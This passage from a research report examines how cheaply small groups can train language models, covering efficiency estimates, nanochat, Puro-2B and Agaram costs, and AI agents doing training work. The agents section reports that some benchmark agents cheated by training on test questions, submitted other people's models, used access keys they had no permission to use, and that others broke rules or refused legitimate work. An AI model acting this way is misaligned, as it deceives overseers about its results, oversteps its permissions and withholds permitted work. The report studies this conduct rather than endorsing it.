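The other big change is a new rule for dividing a budget between parameters and tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed the older rule in 2020, and the newer one takes its name from a model called Chinchilla. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give:

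| Rule | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | About 220 billion | About 75 billion |
| Chinchilla | About 15 billion | About 1.1 trillion |

The newer split gives a gain of about 7 times at that budget and almost none at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Although this counts as an algorithmic gain, it requires 15 times as much text. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would have been too few, but FineWeb-Edu has enough. Public datasets therefore helped make one of the two big algorithmic gains usable outside companies.

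Together with the smaller improvements, these two changes explain a factor of 6,930 out of the 22,000. That leaves a factor of about 3 for better data, better tokenizers and anything else the team didn't test. This remainder is not a reliable measure of the value of data, because it varies widely with the estimate of the explained gain. A later version of the paper lowers the explained gain to 3,360, which raises the remainder to about 6.5. The team also varied the measured gap in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves by a quarter in either direction. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the explained gain then ranges from 485 to 35,860, and the remainder from 45 to less than 1.

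The experiments also could not detect a better dataset, because every model was trained on the same one, C4. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress by loss, which works for comparing designs on one body of text but works badly for comparing datasets, since a model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts poorly. For data, they relied on earlier research. DCLM-Baseline's developers claim a tenfold gain, but most of the common web datasets in their study were within a factor of 3 of one another at budgets between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP.

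The findings that data matters more and that algorithms matter more conflict less than they seem to. The transformer, the largest algorithmic gain, dates from 2017, so even the oldest recipe in the 2026 experiment already included it. Both teams found that later changes to the model brought modest gains at small budgets. The remaining disagreement is mainly about large models, which neither team tested.

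### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues study models that companies have released, rather than small experiments. They took each leading model's score on their capability scale and subtracted the score its training compute would predict. The remainder rose by 0.297 points a year. Dividing by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

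The range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, because the three Llama families give very different estimates of the benefit of extra compute. The method also groups data and algorithms together, so it can't show which contributed more. It also assumes that the yearly gain is the same at every budget, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Anson Ho, who also led the sixfold estimate, discusses the dispute in an essay published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho now guesses that training as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year, with 80% confidence that the figure lies between 2 and 50. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds such a large gain hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, and thinks that better data and the growing benefit from a few algorithms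 both contributed much of it.

The essay's evidence for data is that AI companies spend billions on it, and that models kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little. An algorithm that helps only at larger compute budgets can't easily explain that improvement. Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues measured transformers only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and LSTMs only up to 10¹⁷, before extending the curves "heroically" to 10²³. But Ho isn't sure that either explanation, data or algorithms, fits the numbers.

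Some apparent gains from data come from computing that someone else has already done. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The implied gain of more than 30 times excludes the compute used to train BERT. The public synthetic datasets in the previous section also rely on computing done by others. The 2026 experiment excluded synthetic text, so its factor of 12 may understate the gain from data that anyone can now download.

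Epoch AI's essay also explains that if many people can copy each improvement, then soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to train such models themselves. How soon depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. The European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP, 10,000 times the largest run in the 2026 experiment. The last column below shows how long a 10,000-fold fall in the compute requirement would take at a constant rate.

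| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Years to a 10,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experiment, data alone | Small models, easy tests | 1.51 | 22 |
| 2026 experiment, data and recipe | Small models, easy tests | 1.57 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues | Released models, mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) | 5 |
| Epoch AI's guess | All training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 10 (2 to 50) | 4 |

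The range from four years to two decades is too wide to be useful for planning. The low estimates of the gain from better data come from controlled experiments, but they leave out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and methods that work only at scale. The high estimates, which produce the four-year figure, include more of what companies do. Some of that relies on private data and very large budgets that a small group doesn't have, so four years is probably too short for people working from public materials.

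### Small models and large ones

A twelvefold gain from better data may well shrink in a much larger model. A small model has little capacity, so every page of advertising it learns from takes the place of something useful, whereas a large model can learn from many junk pages and still learn from the good ones.

Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training a model for that long on FineWeb-Edu alone would mean going through the dataset almost 28 times. A model learns less from that much repetition than from fresh text of lower quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

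That point seems to lie well above the budgets in the 2026 experiment. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-fold rule. It beat MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 40% less compute. The two models differed in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it suggests that careful filtering helps more than just toy models.

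Recipes probably matter more than they appear to in small experiments. According to the 2026 experimenters, many design changes helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they stopped training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A run that fits on a single chip rarely runs into these problems.

Frontier companies therefore have reason to treat the small-scale results with caution, but hobbyists and small laboratories work at roughly the scale of the experiments. A *nanochat* run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only four times the largest compute budget in the 2026 experiment. New algorithms have helped developers at this scale less than those at the frontier. According to Forethought's account of figures from Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for those who stayed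 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which has been public since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones.

Better public data has the opposite tendency, since it helps most where computing is scarce. But even with the joint 15-fold gain, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP today matches a 2019 run of 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still less than a six-hundredth of the Commission's threshold. Karpathy compares talking to the finished nanochat model to talking to a kindergartener.

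## What tutorials, courses and published code teach

A dataset is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to train on it. Free courses explain how models work, public repositories provide code that runs without changes, and a few organisations have described what went wrong in their own large training runs. Each source covers something the others may not, since a beginner can run a training script without understanding it, and an engineer who understands the code can still lose days to a storage fault.

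### Courses

Practical Deep Learning for Coders, from the teaching group fast.ai, is probably the best-known free course for beginners. It is for people who can already program, and it starts with working models, leaving most of the theory for later. Students train an image classifier in the first lesson.

In Stanford's CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, students write a tokenizer, a transformer and the training code themselves. They also make the code run efficiently, use small runs to predict the results of large ones, filter raw web pages and train a model with reinforcement learning. The course assumes fluent Python and earlier classes in machine learning. Stanford puts the lectures and assignments online, so an outsider can do much of the same work, but without the university's machines or feedback from its teachers.

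### nanochat

Karpathy's *nanochat* covers every stage of building a chatbot in one small program. It had about 8,000 lines of code at its launch in October 2025, according to Simon Willison's note on the project. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's program for training large models, at 269,000 lines and marks it as hard for beginners. An early description of *nanochat* calls it the planned final project of LLM101n, a course under development at Eureka Labs.

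A single script trains the tokenizer, then pretrains, fine-tunes and tests the model. Another command opens a chat page in a web browser. The launch version was pretrained on about 24 gigabytes of text from FineWeb-Edu, then trained on 460,000 conversations, 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 8,000 school mathematics problems. A last round of fine-tuning used 21,400 more examples. All of this data is public, and the user doesn't have to choose any of it.

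The user does choose the depth, which is the number of layers in the model. The program works out the other settings from it, including the width of each layer, the learning rate and the length of the training run. The width rises in proportion to the depth, and the amount of text rises with the number of weights, so roughly

weights ∝ depth × width² ∝ depth³

compute ∝ weights × tokens ∝ depth⁶

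Doubling the depth gives a model about eight times as large, which takes about 64 times as much computing to train. A beginner could not guess good settings for each size, but Karpathy found them by experiment. He accepts a change to the code only if it works at every depth.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. Each chip then cost $8 an hour, for a total of about $43,000 according to nanochat's notes. The two-hour ClimbMix run that matched GPT-2's score in March 2026 used eight chips at $3 an hour each and cost about $48. Renting spare capacity, which the provider can take back at any time, brings the price closer to $15.

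Much of that reduction is recent. At launch, nanochat took 12 hours to do slightly better than GPT-2, and that run would have cost about $290. The price then fell sixfold in five months. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists an even faster run from 14 March, which took 1.65 hours, or about $40. These prices cover one successful run. The fall since 2019 reflects faster chips and better data as well as better code.

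The resulting model is weak, as Karpathy's comparison with a kindergartener suggests. Willison asked a copy that someone else had trained about dogs, and it replied in fluent English that it was a vet who had worked with over 1,000 dogs.

The instructions are thorough for anyone who rents the recommended machine. On a chip with less memory, the user lowers one setting, the batch size, until the model fits. If it still doesn't fit at the lowest value, Karpathy writes, "you'll have to know a bit more what you're doing". Anyone who gets stuck can use a discussion page, a chat channel or an AI tool that answers questions about the code.

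### What goes wrong in large runs

Hugging Face's playbook describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. By the six-fold rule, that took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as a nanochat run. The team used 384 H100 chips for nearly a month. Most of the engineers had done this before, and they had tested the design on shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, but four things still went wrong.

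Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The dataset took up 24 terabytes on a shared storage system that was already nearly full, so the system kept moving parts of the dataset to slower storage and fetching them back. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare with the data already loaded in case one failed.

The speed still dropped from time to time. The engineers suspected the hardware until they found they could reproduce the problem on any single machine. The cause was the program that feeds text to the model. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so the short tests had hardly shown the problem.

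After they replaced that program with an older one, the loss became erratic. The older program read long documents from start to finish, so a single low-quality code file could fill an entire batch. The team shuffled the text and started again.

The fourth fault was the most expensive. For two days the loss fell and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But after about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than its predecessor had at the same stage, although the predecessor was little more than half its size. SmolLM3 was too big for one chip, so the program split each layer between two, and it had used the same random seed for both halves. The two halves therefore started with related weights instead of independent ones. The correction took a few lines of code, but the team had to restart training from the beginning.

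*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a public lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, divides the subject similarly. The plan allows about 30 minutes for starting a run and 60 for keeping it going, with topics such as hardware failures, shared storage and automatic restarts.

Accounts like these help others avoid the same mistakes, but they help less with new faults. Hugging Face writes that "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you", even for people who have trained a dozen models. The team caught the faulty seeds only because it had saved copies of the earlier model throughout its training. Newcomers have no earlier model of their own, but some open-recipe projects, including AI2's OLMo, publish such copies. Hugging Face recommends asking for them.

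### The argument from weapons research

Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline". The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar claim about weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense have been uninvented. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares this knowledge to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches with a long list of instructions.

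MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, made in 1942, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because tasks that had looked like routine engineering proved very hard. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But the Soviet Union had been devastated by war and also had to produce the plutonium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so its case is weaker evidence than it first appears.

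Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes the same case about biology. A Soviet plant received extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, but needed five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and they then had to adapt the process to their own site. The paper adds that some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. On this view, AI advice doesn't solve the problem because a novice can't tell when the advice is wrong. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) also found that secrecy makes learning harder by limiting how knowledge can spread within a programme.

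In the 1960s, however, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they produced a successful design but did not build the bomb.

Tacit knowledge also seems to matter more in some fields than in others. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a review of research on synthetic biology and its misuse, cites a study of the Aum Shinrikyo cult which concluded that biological weapons require more hands-on skill than chemical ones. It also cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who finds that even using a bread machine with a manual takes tacit knowledge. If that is right, the useful question for AI is how much tacit knowledge a builder needs and how quickly they can acquire it.

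### How far the argument carries over to software

Turning a design into a working product takes much less work in software than in hardware. A laboratory with a stolen blueprint still has to make the parts, while someone who downloads nanochat has the same program that Karpathy ran and can rent the same type of machine to run it on. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which covers anything that people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents or computer files. Working code fits that definition, and a computer can also carry out its instructions directly. An engineer's feel for a good learning rate is tacit, but once someone writes it into a program as a formula, people who have never heard of learning rates can use it.

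Mistakes at small scale also waste little time or money. Karpathy likes to test ideas on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes. For $1,000, a learner could repeat the full nanochat run about 20 times. Weapons designers, by contrast, told MacKenzie and Spinardi that nuclear tests were the ultimate check on their computer models. They said they thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive energy.

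These advantages shrink as runs get larger. Hugging Face had trained for two days on 384 chips before it noticed the faulty seeds, using about 18,000 chip-hours, worth some $55,000 at nanochat's rental price. An inexperienced team might have finished the month with a poor model and no idea why. The argument from weapons research therefore applies weakly to a hobbyist's model and much more strongly to a run like SmolLM3's.

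Secrecy probably hinders learning AI less than it hinders a weapons programme. A member of a covert group can read the same guides a student reads and ask questions under a false name. Working beside experienced people is much harder to arrange, although some armed groups have tried to teach AI skills in person.

### What learners achieve

There is much less evidence about how far ordinary learners get with this material. Most people who enrol in free online courses never finish them, but completion rates are a poor measure of skill, because some people leave after the lesson they needed and some who finish still can't train a model without help.

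The known successes come from an unusual group. The 36 people whose records METR counted in the NanoGPT speedrun chose to enter, and nobody counted those who tried and gave up. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, but its examples of teams that improve quickly are Qwen and DeepSeek, which release new models frequently. It says that a team that trains a model every quarter learns much faster than one that trains a model every year. A group that can afford only one large run can't learn from repeated runs in this way.

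To test the public guides properly, researchers would give them to some beginners and not to others, then compare the models the two groups trained. Research on AI agents comes close to this, with agents in place of human beginners.

### AI agents in place of experience

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, write files and react to the results. If an agent can do an experienced engineer's work, the person instructing it may not need that experience.

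*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a small pretrained model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. The agents received no starter code, data or settings. The benchmark used four models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, medical advice, creative writing and the use of software tools. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had fine-tuned.

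Much of what the agents taught the models may have been how to format an answer, since the same models scored 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Agents did much better on narrow goals. One fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which is meant for many other tasks too.

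A log from one run shows the sort of practical judgement that is hard to teach in a tutorial. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent, was training a model to write code and began with about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, with less than 40% done. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished training, traced an error in the next step to a missing file, and used the remaining time for another round. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

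Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for such cheating. A beginner who asked only for a high score might never find out that the new model had learned nothing, a problem very similar to the one Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises about advice that novices can't check.

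Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, used the same tests to measure how much written experience helps. Some agents had only a command line, while others also had workflows, rules and scripts that recorded how engineers prepare data, train, evaluate and keep notes. With this help, GPT-5.4's average rose from 23.2 to 26.9. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1 to 19.6, a gain about twice as large. Smaller agent models did poorly in this setting, so agents seem to need some ability already to benefit from the guidance.

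The guidance also had to be complete. On one of the four models, agents scored 32.6 with the full set and 26.7 with only a command line. When Yu and colleagues removed just the instructions for training, the score fell to 20.2, lower than with no guidance. Human learners may respond differently, and the set included working scripts as well as advice, so the experiment can't show how much a tutorial alone would help.

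Companies already distribute know-how as instructions for AI models. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* describes a set of instructions that lets Claude handle a fine-tuning job from a one-sentence request. Claude checks the data, picks the hardware, reports the estimated cost, starts the job and helps with errors.

Agents improved quickly during 2026. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 agents on six tasks that cover most of the work of building an AI system. In one task, agents had 12 hours on four NVIDIA GB300 chips to design and pretrain a language model from scratch, given a basic version of Karpathy's older nanoGPT code and 8 million documents. In another, they had to build the software for reinforcement learning and use it to train a coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built reference on all six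 tasks. It scored 1.25 overall, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

The agents were compared with existing programs and published recipes, not with experts working under the same time limit. The pretraining baseline was the recipe for AI2's OLMo 2, which AI2 had designed for much longer runs, whereas the agents could tune everything for one goal and a 12-hour limit. The result shows that Opus 5.5 could start from very little code and do at least as well as a good published recipe, which is a skill beginners lack. It doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is better than the best engineers. The agents had no internet access, so Opus 5.5 had to rely on what it had learned in training, which presumably included many of the tutorials and much of the code that people have published.

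Agents are still weak at coming up with new ideas. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, found them very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but dependent on human records for further progress. Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex could spend hours on the same few settings. A lack of new ideas matters little to someone who only wants to follow a recipe. Agents can also find faults that experts have missed. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes about 20 improvements that agents made to nanochat in two days, including adding a scaling factor that Karpathy had left out.

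The agents' reliability still varies. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build models for images, language and other data from scratch on one graphics card, some agents broke the rules and others refused legitimate work. The strongest agents are also hosted models, which leaves their developers some control. The best open-weight agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored below all three proprietary agents but was the cheapest, at $4.36. Either kind of agent already runs on a far better general model than it could train on a rented machine, so it is more useful for building a narrow system or changing an existing model.

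## What a small group can train, and at what price

A small group can afford some of the budgets between that of the $48 nanochat run and that of SmolLM3, which Hugging Face trained on 384 chips for a month. The best-documented run in that range comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Puro-2B*) trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used RTX 5090s, graphics cards that NVIDIA sells to consumers, and put the cost at about $6,900. They published the weights, code and data recipe in August 2026.

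Puro-2B is a far better model than nanochat. It gets 57% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, solves 60% of a set of school mathematics problems and writes working code for 31% of a set of short programming tasks. The team compared it with Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. A shorter version of the run, costing about $4,400, averaged 55.5 over 15 tests, against 55.1 for Qwen2-1.5B. It was weaker than Qwen2-1.5B at mathematics and code but made up the difference on reasoning and general knowledge. The full run averaged 57.8, close to but below Qwen2.5-1.5B's 60.7.

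### How the team chose its data

The team had much more public text than it could afford to train on. After removing duplicates within large web collections such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, it ran a small experiment on each candidate. Each experiment started with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, which the team trained for 2,000 more steps while raising the share of candidate text to 80%. The team then scored the resulting model on 15 tests to learn what the candidate text was useful for.

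The team ran four experiments on each collection that had more than 50 billion tokens and existing quality ratings, using slices from different points in the ranking. For each medium-sized collection, and each large one without ratings, it ran one experiment on a random slice of 4 billion tokens. It didn't test collections under 5 billion tokens. The top slice of DCLM ranked third among all the candidates, while a slice a quarter of the way down ranked eleventh, so the team kept only about the best 5% of DCLM for the second phase of training.

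The experiments showed, for instance, that text which helped with code tended to help less with general knowledge, but Luo and colleagues still set the final proportions by hand. English text fell from 73% in the first phase to 59% in the second, while mathematics rose from 7% to 18% and code from 8% to 12%.

The order of the text also mattered. In the second phase, the team sorted each rated source so that the best text came last. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, which would have wasted the best text, so the team held the size of the adjustments constant for the last stretch and averaged six saved copies of the model. This raised the average score to 57.8, from 56.0 with the same text in random order. Luo and colleagues estimate that reaching the same score with random order would have cost about $16,550.

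The team trained Puro-2B from random weights but relied on earlier work by companies. The experiments needed an Alibaba model, and the training text includes synthetic examples that other models generated.

### What the price leaves out

The $6,900 covers 22,514 card-hours at about 31 cents each, a rate the public can't easily get. NVIDIA's licence terms restrict the rental of these cards, so the team calculated the rate by spreading the cost of its own hardware and electricity over five years, which comes to $1,763 a month for an eight-card server. The second phase used 12 of these servers, which would cost nearly $1.3 million over the five years. A group that needs them for 18 days has to find an owner willing to share them.

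A group could instead rent data-centre chips. The paper estimates the cost of other companies' models by assuming H100s that run at 70% of their top speed and rent for $3.25 an hour. The same method gives about $22,000 for Puro-2B's 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Few teams reach 70%, so many would pay more, although the low-precision arithmetic that the Tsinghua team used could reduce the cost.

The team ran the first phase on 24 cards in just over ten days, then expanded to 96 with cards lent by Yanfu Investments and finished the second phase in another seven days. At the speed of the first phase, the whole run would have taken about 33 days on 24 cards. The loan therefore saved about two weeks on the final model, and it must have helped with the experiments too.

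The $6,900 excludes those experiments, as well as data preparation, failed runs, fine-tuning, testing, storage, networking and wages. The paper gives enough detail to estimate some of these costs. To see how scores rise with spending, the team repeated the second phase five times, each at a different length, with the text in random order. These runs processed 1.86 trillion tokens, more than the finished model did in all its training, and would have cost about $9,800 at the same hourly rate. One of them produced the $4,400 model. Tests of the training method and number format on smaller models used about another tenth of the final run's FLOP. That brings the total to roughly $17,000, excluding the data experiments, failed runs and salaries. Someone repeating the published recipe can skip most of this work, so $6,900 is a reasonable estimate for a copy made on borrowed or shared cards.

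The team was also unusually skilled. It had already trained a similar model, Kaiyuan-2B, on a different type of chip, and some of its members had invented methods that the recipe uses. NVIDIA's software stops consumer cards from exchanging data directly, which slows training on many cards at once. The team got around this with a modified driver, which made one common exchange of data between eight cards almost twice as fast. It also altered a second piece of NVIDIA software to speed up traffic between servers, but says the licence prevents it from publishing the details. The recipe works without these changes, but more slowly.

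Some of the test scores may be too high. Luo and colleagues built their training set mainly from datasets that others had already processed, and they did not check all of it for test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill. The team's main evidence against this is that the model trained on sorted text kept its lead after identical fine-tuning, by about 2 points on school mathematics and 1.2 points across the 15 tests. However, a model could also retain memorised answers through fine-tuning, so this doesn't rule out inflated scores. The team also tried two versions of the final stage and released the one that scored 57.8 instead of the one that scored 56.8, which slightly inflates the reported score. The 0.4-point lead over Qwen2-1.5B is small enough to treat as a tie.

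Even so, Qwen2-1.5B would cost about $84,000 to train by the paper's estimate, 19 times as much as the model that tied with it. That model needed roughly a sixth of the FLOP, and the rest of the saving comes from the cheap cards. A sixfold reduction in FLOP over about two years is faster than the rate measured in the small experiments on data and recipes, but slower than the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for released models.

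### Cheaper and dearer runs

A three-person Tamil-language project used far less computing than Puro-2B but cost more. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, report spending about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services on two models. The second, with 2.5 billion parameters, was trained on 50 billion tokens using one server with eight H100s. By the six-fold rule, that took 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Puro-2B's total.

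At the Puro-2B paper's H100 rate and assumed speed, pretraining the second Agaram model would have cost about $1,000. Even at half that speed, it would account for only about a seventh of the $13,900 budget, which also had to cover the first model and the fine-tuning of both. The budget excludes wages. It is therefore a better guide than the Puro-2B figure to what a newcomer is likely to spend.

The Agaram project also shows that much of the effort goes into data. Kumaresan began collecting it in December 2025, and the team released the chat model in late October 2026. A search of 178 datasets on Hugging Face and 136 on another site, Kaggle, found no large, clean collection of Tamil prose to add to the web text, so the team converted 625,048 scanned pages into text. Its automatic filters then discarded some usable text. Kumaresan and a volunteer read 41 passages that one rule had rejected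 and found that 37 were usable.

Attempts to train the first model on rented machines also failed for about three weeks, because connections between the chips dropped or the program could not resume from a saved copy. In the run that worked, the server shut itself down before anyone had copied the last save, and the team had to redo 4,221 steps. The finished model was weak at open conversation, and after two months of fine-tuning the team started again with a new one. Kumaresan had built language models before, so a complete beginner might well have needed longer.

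The second model, Agaram, translates well. It scored 56.9 on a standard test of translation into Tamil, compared with 49.2 for Sarvam-1, a model of similar size trained on about 80 times as many tokens in eleven languages. Agaram had an advantage in this comparison because it had been fine-tuned on translation, while Sarvam-1 had not been fine-tuned. Kumaresan and colleagues say that the model still lacks factual knowledge and doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. A small group can therefore build a model that does well in a neglected language or a narrow task long before it can build a good general assistant.

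Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the SmolLM3 run would cost $719,000. That is 104 times the price of Puro-2B for about 12 times the FLOP, and the price gap is wider than the FLOP gap because the estimate uses the market price of H100s. SmolLM3 averages 65.9 on the same 15 tests, 8 points more than Puro-2B. YuLan-Mini, a Chinese open-recipe model with 2.4 billion parameters, scores 58.8 for an estimated $48,000, so Puro-2B's low price owes at least as much to its hardware as to its recipe.

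| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported or estimated cost | Compute needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $48, final run | 2.5 million times |
| Agaram 2.5B | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | $13,900, whole project with an earlier model, no wages | 130,000 times |
| Puro-2B, shorter run | 1.1 × 10²² | $4,400, final run on the team's own terms | 9,000 times |
| Puro-2B, full run | 1.7 × 10²² | $6,900, final run on the team's own terms | 6,000 times |
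| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | $719,000, final run at H100 rental prices | 500 times |

Groups without much money have been training language models for years, usually on someone else's machines. EleutherAI formed in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted model. It never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but it released GPT-J, with 6 billion, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in 2022. Google supplied the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied them for GPT-NeoX. Training GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens took nearly the same number of FLOP as training Puro-2B. Volunteers with borrowed chips could therefore already complete a run of that size five years earlier, and the biggest change since then is the quality of the resulting model.

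Pooling machines over the internet is another way to get computing power. In 2024 Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines that contributors supplied on three continents. Training on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is between the totals for Puro-2B and SmolLM3. Much larger open-recipe runs have needed the backing of an institution. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA, which makes its own chips, trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on 20 trillion tokens. None of these approaches would suit a group that has to stay hidden, since a lender, a university or the contributors would know about the project.

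### The distance to the frontier

Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use to train their best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

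A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 6,000 times as much compute as Puro-2B's. The 96 cards from the second phase would take around 170 years to complete it, if they could run so large a model at all. Renting H100s for the run at $3.25 an hour would cost about $130 million, even if they ran at 70% of their top speed.

"Most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. In a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would make the gap 18,000-fold. Companies also have better models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, the latest of which scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

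The size of the final training run is only part of the difference. Josh You estimates for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $130 million training run is just over 1% of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but some pays for research that outsiders never see.

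Research takes computing because most ideas fail, and nobody can tell which ones will work without trying them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to describe this:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a team that matched a leading company in talent but had a thousandth of its research computing would progress about 22 times more slowly. The exponents are rough guesses, but the general point that limited computing slows research fits the experience at Tsinghua, where the comparison runs for one small model processed more text than the model's own training run.

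Reinforcement learning makes up another part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have published how well their models predict text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares those results with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same starting point but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137, so bigger or better pretraining had added less capability than the later training did.

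The public recipes a small group can copy mostly cover pretraining and simple fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Puro-2B on worked examples and left training it as an agent for later. Reinforcement learning at a company's scale requires many practice environments, most of which are private, and a model that can already do some of the tasks. A 2-billion-parameter model would often fail every attempt and so have little to learn from.

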